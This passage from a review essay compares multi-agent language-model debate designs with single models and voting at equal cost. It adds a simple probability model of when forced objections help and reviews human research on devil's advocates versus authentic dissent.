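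Both adversarial designs scored below the stronger model alone with all six pairs. Adding DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, didn't bring them up to that baseline. In the first two rows, which contain the same models, swapping the judge alone changed the score for assigned sides by 24 points.

F2 makes the losses look larger than they are. If 60 percent of the responses contain a mistake, a model that flags every response gets an F2 of 88, so a debater that argues "no mistake here" can only lower the score unless the judge knows when to ignore it. On F1, which weights the two kinds of error equally, Multi-Persona still loses to the best single model with every pair, but by a smaller margin of 6 to 35 points.

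Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They treat assigned-sides debate as a game of cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and each debater gains only by persuading the judge. Such games always have an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the truth and a sensible judge ignores them. Competition therefore can't guarantee that the judge learns anything. They accept that better equilibria exist, and that Khan and colleagues found debates informative when only the debaters could read the story.

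The same theory ranks collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking second and competitive debate last, partly because it defines the score of competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the scores of the other two by their best. The game also assumes that debaters want to win. Nobody rewards these models for winning, so any desire to win must come from the wording of the prompt.

Collaborative debate had a real but small advantage in the experiments. Over ten runs, it beat the stronger model alone by 2.6 and 2.1 points when the debaters were about equally good, but debate between GPT-4o-mini and the weaker Mistral scored 1.5 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. At about 14,700 tokens per sample, collaborative debate also beat self-consistency with 14 answers from GPT-4o-mini or from Llama, so its advantage held at equal token use, which is not true of most debate results.

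The collaborative version has advantages other than its friendlier instructions. A program checks every quotation against the source text, debaters list possible faults in their own claims, and the debate takes place only if the two initial answers differ. Assigned-sides debate improved when it was also limited to cases where the initial answers differed, but it still did worse than the collaborative version. The contest between the debaters is the most likely reason, but the main comparison changes several things at once.

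The collaborative design didn't beat a single model on GSM8K. It scored 90.6 percent with 16 calls, while Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 90.8. When debaters were assigned sides, accuracy fell from 88.4 percent with 4 calls to 47.4 with 8 and 56.4 with 16, because more calls gave the opposition more chances to do harm.

### What happens at equal cost?

Most studies that match the budget find little or no advantage for cooperative debate. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, debate beat a single debater by 5.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but a vote over the same number of independently sampled answers, nine, beat debate by 2.3 points. On the other three tasks, debate and the vote were indistinguishable. Debate still changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

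*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate was slightly more accurate than voting on average under the same compute limit. Debate did better on many individual questions and worse on many others, so the differences mostly cancelled out. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that, for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, debate among copies of a model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy correct itself alone, and its accuracy was similar or worse.

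*Think More or Read More?* (2026) explains part of this by considering debaters with a fixed token budget. In a group of n debaters whose messages are each m tokens long, each debater uses (n − 1)m tokens to read the others' messages. A model that samples alone can use those tokens for its own reasoning. If more reasoning never hurts, self-consistency does at least as well as debate unless reading the messages raises the best accuracy a debater can reach. Whether it does has to be tested, and it is most likely to when the debaters have different knowledge.

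*WISE* (2025) presents a debate system that mixes models and works with images. On the SMART-840 benchmark, the system beat a version of self-consistency that asked each model eight times, at a similar compute budget. The researchers were testing their own system, so an outside replication would be useful.

The literature review in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes another result in debate's favour, from a workshop paper that is probably *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, which Qian cites. Debate scored 1.3 points above self-consistency when both had the same estimated running time, a difference within the margin of error. In that experiment, every debate and voting setup with an 8B model did worse than one chain-of-thought answer from the 70B model of the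 same family. The review also describes a contrary result, in which a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts when every system had the same limit on reasoning tokens.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran their own comparison on 300 claims from a fact-checking dataset, each with a fixed packet of evidence. In their debate-like system, the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each propose findings backed by quotations. A program checks the quotations, an auditor judges what each one establishes, and fixed rules turn the accepted findings into a verdict. The table shows the results with a 9B Qwen model in every role.

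| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The vote got 32 more claims right than the Tribunal while using nearly the same number of tokens. The Tribunal fell behind more by leaving claims undecided than by deciding them wrongly. It gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge got right. Of the claims each decided, the Tribunal got 78 percent right and the judge 75 percent.

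The sample also puts the Tribunal at a disadvantage, because 45 of the claims have conflicting evidence, a verdict its rules almost never produce. Without those claims, the vote still leads 190 to 164. When used as a second opinion, the Tribunal improved the judge about as much as voting did, again at a similar cost.

However, this is weak evidence about the effect of telling debaters to disagree. The challenger looks for counter-evidence but never sees the advocate's findings, so it cannot dispute them. Either role may also propose evidence for or against the claim.

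### What did each study test?

None of these re-evaluations removed the instruction to disagree while keeping the rest of the debate unchanged. Their results therefore apply to whole systems, and the judge, the answer format and the number of rounds may also have contributed to the poor performance. Only two studies, the older ones by Liang and colleagues and by Smit and colleagues, changed little besides a sentence about agreement.

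| Study | Result for ordered opposition | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Translations were worse when both sides had to disagree on every point than with a milder instruction | The prompt |
| Smit and colleagues | Asking for more agreement raised accuracy on medical questions and lowered it on counter-intuitive arithmetic | The prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | No wins and 28 losses in 36 comparisons with one cheaper answer | The whole system |
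| Choi and colleagues | None in the round-by-round results, which cover debates without the order | Cooperative debate |
| *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* | Not tested | Cooperative debate |
| Li, Duan and colleagues | Last with all five text models; slightly better than a direct answer with two of five models on images | The whole system |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | 4 to 13 points below one call on three tests | The whole system |
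| Chen and colleagues | Two adversarial designs scored below the stronger model alone with all six pairs | The whole system; the collaborative rival differed in more than its instructions |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | 164 correct verdicts, compared with 196 for a vote at similar cost | The whole system, with a challenger that never reads the advocate's findings |

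## When does ordered opposition help, and when is it only noise?

Tit-for-tat debate did well on trick questions and badly on most ordinary tests. This could be because an objection can improve the outcome only if the first answer is wrong.

### A simple model of one objection

The following model is only an illustration. The affirmative debater's answer is right with probability p, and the opposing debater objects to it, as ordered. If the answer is right, the judge keeps it with probability k. If it is wrong, the opposing debater offers the right answer with probability r, and the judge accepts that correction with probability s. The accuracy of the debate is

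pk + (1 − p)rs.

Without the debate, accuracy would be p, so opposition helps only if

(1 − p)rs > p(1 − k).

The same condition applied to Liang and colleagues' arithmetic test, but here the rate of correction depends on one participant finding the right answer and another recognising it.

The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate, using the made-up values k = 0.85, r = 0.3 and s = 0.6. The last column is for a debater told to object only when it finds an error.

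| First answers | After ordered opposition | After conditional objection |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 35 | 34 |
| 60 | 58 | 62 |
| 90 | 78 | 87 |

Ordered opposition helps when p is below rs/(rs + 1 − k), which here is 0.18/0.33, or about 55 percent, and does harm when p is above that.

The first two rows start from roughly GPT-3.5's accuracy on counter-intuitive arithmetic and on MedQA, where opposite levels of agreement worked best. The results in these rows are close to the 37 and 58 percent that the real debates reached, but this is not evidence for the model, because it is easy to match two results by adjusting two quantities, k and rs.

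The number of possible answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, an opponent that must take the other side is right whenever the first answer is wrong, so r is 1. With the same judge, the break-even point rises from 55 to 80 percent. On an open question, the opponent can easily replace one wrong answer with another.

Even a good opponent helps little if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge in the example accepts a right correction 60 percent of the time and gives up a right answer 15 percent of the time. If it decided by coin toss instead, opposition with r = 0.3 would help only when fewer than 23 percent of first answers were right, so opposition would lower accuracy even on the arithmetic test.

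Repeating the objection lowers accuracy further when the first answer is usually right. If the opposing debater attacks whichever answer survived the previous round, and the probabilities stay the same, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side. Over three rounds, it falls from 90 percent to 78, 70 and 65 percent, or rises from 26 percent to 35, 42 and 46 percent.

The model leaves out a lot. It doesn't allow the affirmative debater to correct itself, although that is roughly what happened with Alice's walk, or the judge to work out its own answer. It also treats k and s as separate, although a judge's leaning towards the opponent affects both. And it compares the debate only with the debate's first answer, which is easier to beat than a vote.

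Conditional objection mainly raises k. If the opposing debater agrees with a right answer, there is no objection to mislead the judge. In the table, the debater objects to one-third of right answers and two-thirds of wrong ones. This raises k from 0.85 to 0.95 but lowers r from 0.3 to 0.2, because the debater misses some errors. The break-even point rises to about 71 percent. The unconditional order does better only when fewer than 37.5 percent of first answers are right. The table probably overstates the loss in r, since the errors a debater notices are likely to be the ones it can fix.

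### Debating only the doubtful answers

Another way to protect right answers is to skip the debate when the first answer looks sound, as Fan, Yoon and Ji's system *iMAD* (2026) does. They first ran Liang and colleagues' debate on every question in six tests, three with text and three with images, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They counted how often the debate overturned a right answer from a single chain-of-thought call and how often it corrected a wrong one.

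The first three numeric columns in the table are percentages of all questions, and the others are calculated from them. k is the percentage of right answers that stayed right after the debate, and rs is the percentage of wrong answers that the debate corrected.

| Test | First answers right | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | k | rs | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.3 | 14.0 | 19.1 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
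| MedQA | 76.6 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 91 | 51 | 86 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 93 | 41 | 85 |
| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 95 | 56 | 92 |
| MMLU | 86.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 95 | 52 | 92 |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 96 | 42 | 92 |

Debate raised accuracy on all six tests by 1.5 to 5.3 points, which contradicts most re-evaluations of this design. It also beat a vote of five on every test, using fewer tokens on five of the six.

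This result may not extend far. Gemini's 71.3 percent on GSM8K is strangely low, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.1 percent with chain of thought in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues limited output to 512 tokens by default. If that limit cut off some answers, debate would help simply by giving the model more tokens. Their default temperature of 0 may also have weakened the vote, as it may have in Liang and colleagues' tests. The vote gained only 0.1 points on VQA-v2 and 0.2 on ScienceQA.

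A weakness of the simple model is that it keeps k fixed. In these counts, k rises with each row of the table, from 80 to 96 percent, as first answers become more accurate, presumably because questions that are easy for the first debater are also easy for the judge. The illustration's fall from 90 to 78 percent is therefore probably too steep for this language model, though other language models lost at least that much on easy tests.

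To decide when to debate, *iMAD* has the model answer the question, argue for a plausible alternative, and state its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and readability, and passes them to a small neural network along with the confidence score. The debate goes ahead if the network's output is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that were not among the six tests.

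| Test | Questions debated (%) | First answers right among these (%) | Accuracy, always debating | Accuracy, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.9 | 14 | 76.4 | 84.8 |
| MedQA | 13.5 | 40 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| VQA-v2 | 7.2 | 35 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| ScienceQA | 10.1 | 44 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| MMLU | 7.5 | 48 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| OKVQA | 4.4 | 41 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

On every test, most first answers were right, but fewer than half were right among the questions the system chose to debate. On GSM8K, debating only those questions avoided 11.3 of the 14.0 points of damage and kept 16.2 of the 19.1 points of corrections. On MMLU, the system missed about half of the possible corrections, which Fan and colleagues attribute to wrong answers that sound fluent and confident.

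Except on GSM8K, selecting which questions to debate improved accuracy little over debating all of them. Its main benefit was using fewer tokens, with 1,300 per question on MedQA instead of 4,034.

A simpler rule, which starts a debate whenever the model's confidence falls below 0.8, scored 0.9 to 12.2 points lower than the trained network. Gemini was often highly confident in wrong answers.

Debate corrected 86 to 100 percent of the wrong answers on questions the network selected, compared with 25 to 38 percent on those it skipped. This gap is suspiciously large, because the network was trained only on whether an answer was right, not on whether debate would correct it. Unfinished answers could explain part of the gap, since they would be easy both to spot and to fix. To test this, the same doubtful questions could be given to a single model with a longer limit, or decided by a vote. If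 either did as well as debate, the benefit would come from using more compute on doubtful questions and not from opposition.

### When there is no right answer

Stories and research ideas have no single correct answer, so an objection can make a draft better or worse but can't replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. Several different drafts can also be more useful than one that everybody accepts.

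In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (September 2026) tested debate on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical problem-solving and general creative writing. Five copies of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B each wrote a draft and revised it over two rounds after reading the others' drafts. Another copy then chose the best one. The researchers repeated this 15 times per prompt. A much larger model graded the results for quality, and the Vendi Score measured how much five results at a time differed in meaning, from 1 (identical) to 5 (completely distinct).

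The table shows the results for scientific ideas with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 66.5 | 2.54 |
| Best of five drafts, no debate | 67.2 | 2.58 |
| Debate, identical prompts | 74.0 | 2.47 |
| Debate, personas | 72.2 | 2.58 |
| Debate designed to preserve diversity | 71.5 | 3.04 |

Ordinary debate produced better ideas, but ideas from separate debates were more alike. The same happened with Gemma. Choosing the best of five drafts without debate didn't reduce diversity in the same way, so the discussion seems to have caused the loss. The gain in quality is harder to attribute to discussion, because five debaters write 15 drafts during a debate rather than five.

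Personas did little to keep debaters disagreeing. Debaters with different areas of expertise began further apart than identical ones, but their drafts converged about as quickly, and the final results were only about as diverse as single drafts.

Two other changes slowed the convergence. Nguyen and colleagues gave each debater a way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and repeated that instruction in every round. They also showed each debater only the two drafts least similar to its own. The second change slowed convergence more, even though it didn't tell the debaters to differ. On scientific ideas, the diversity score was 2.75 when debaters saw the two most similar drafts, 2.88 when they saw two random drafts, and 3.04 when they saw the two least similar ones, with almost no difference in quality.

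Nguyen and colleagues argue that a loss of diversity within a debate necessarily makes separate debates more alike. This doesn't follow without further assumptions, because five debates could each settle on a single story and still produce five different stories. Their experiments support the weaker claim that keeping drafts distinct within each debate made the final results more varied. People who compared sets of results for 40 prompts judged the new method's sets more diverse in 35 cases.

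No debater in this study was told to disagree. Ordered opposition might keep drafts different for longer, but a critic that attacks every draft might also push all of them towards the safest version. It would be reasonable to evaluate ordered opposition by the range and quality of the drafts, and a judge that picks a single winner would discard much of that range.

### Assigned and authentic dissent among people

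The devil's advocate was originally a Catholic Church official who, from 1587, argued against each candidate for sainthood. Psychologists have since compared people assigned to disagree with people who actually disagree.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth began one such experiment at Berkeley in 1998. Her account of it appears in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. Everyone initially favoured a low amount. The experimenters controlled the messages, so each participant saw two others agree with her. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

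Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts that supported their original position. The assigned objection seems to have helped them convince themselves they were right.

A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether the advocate's real opinion mattered. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted arguments in every condition. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with her arguments, and one known to believe them. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

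People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of the advocates. Whether the advocate believed her own arguments made no difference. The only difference between the sincere dissenter and an advocate known to believe her arguments was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, with no accomplice planted among them. In some groups the members already preferred different options, while in others they all preferred the same one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' bias towards seeking information that supported the option they already favoured.

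Management research is more favorable to devil's advocacy. *Devil's Advocacy in Managerial Decision-Making* (Schwenk, 1984) reviewed field and laboratory studies amid some debate about whether the technique was useful to top managers, and suggested how to use it well. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar results for groups, compared with relying on expert advice without any conflict. Dialectical inquiry adds a counterproposal to the criticism, which makes it closer to tit-for-tat debate.

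These findings conflict less than they appear to because they make different comparisons. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people reached a correct answer. Her results are therefore more relevant to creative tasks than to school maths, and they don't show whether an opposing debater will raise a score on GSM8K.

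### Which parts of the explanation apply to models?

Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to a devil's advocate because they know the person is acting. Someone playing a part shows no courage, and there is no point in trying to change that person's mind. This explanation requires listeners to know that the role was assigned, but a language model debater usually can't see another debater's private instructions, so it has less reason to discount the objection. In Qian's experiment with forced opposition, the recipients weren't told that the opposition was assigned, yet they still rarely changed their answers, so something other than visible role-playing must explain why.

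A direct test would copy Nemeth's design. Researchers could show a model the same objection twice, once with a note saying that its author had been assigned to disagree and once without the note. If the note made no difference to the model's reply, the finding about sincerity in people would probably not apply to that model.

Part of the value of sincerity needs no psychology, though. When a debater objects only for a reason, the fact that it objects is evidence. With the numbers used earlier, it objects to one-third of right answers and two-thirds of wrong ones. If 60 percent of first answers are right, an objection lowers the chance that a particular answer is right to

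(0.6 × ⅓) / (0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ⅔) = 0.2/0.467,

or about 43 percent. If the debater has orders to object every time, the chance stays at 60 percent until somebody examines the argument. A judge that knows about the order should therefore give no weight to the mere existence of an objection. One that doesn't know may count it as evidence and give up right answers too easily.

Models don't face the social risk that can discourage people from dissenting. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, cite earlier research showing that a human devil's advocate risks being ostracised for challenging powerful colleagues. Any reluctance a model has to object must come from its training or its prompt, which a designer can at least try to change. But a person who objects despite the risk also shows that the objection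 matters to them, which a model's objection does not show.

Some people now use language models as devil's advocates for this reason. Lee and colleagues added one to discussions among 96 people, in groups of three senior members and one junior member. The model's counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. The study did not measure whether the groups decided correctly.

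In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) gave a similar role to a model that criticised design students' work. The students knew that a model had written the criticism, but they still reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than students who only reflected on their own work. An opponent can apparently be useful without being sincere. However, a third group, which got written guidance on thinking through conflicts but no opponent, also did better than those who only reflected, so some of the benefit came from being prompted to think about objections. The study was fairly small, with 45 students in three groups.

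Assigned critics may also put less effort into their arguments. Han and Martelaro cite research in which people struggled to argue for things they didn't believe. *Creating contrarian teams*, a Business Standard extract from a book on group decisions, adds that a devil's advocate has little to gain by pressing the point. Nemeth used scripts, so low effort can't explain her results, but real groups have no script. A language model can write a fluent objection without caring about winning, but it may still do less work on the question, as Ni and Zou's models did when a coordinator told them what to answer.

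The defensive reaction that Nemeth observed doesn't clearly appear in models either. If Qian's recipients had behaved like Nemeth's participants, forced opposition should have made them more committed to their positions, but Qwen and Inkling endorsed their earlier positions slightly less. This is only weak evidence, because ratings on a scale and lists of thoughts are different measures.

Difference in knowledge seems the most likely part of authentic dissent to carry over to model debaters. People who sincerely disagree have often noticed or learned something that the others haven't, whereas copies of a model with the same prompt have not. The extract in Business Standard recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing an artificial dissenter, and Qian similarly proposes giving debaters different information. In the simple model, different information could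 raise r, because an opponent with another source can find answers that the first debater couldn't. It could also raise s if the judge can check the source.
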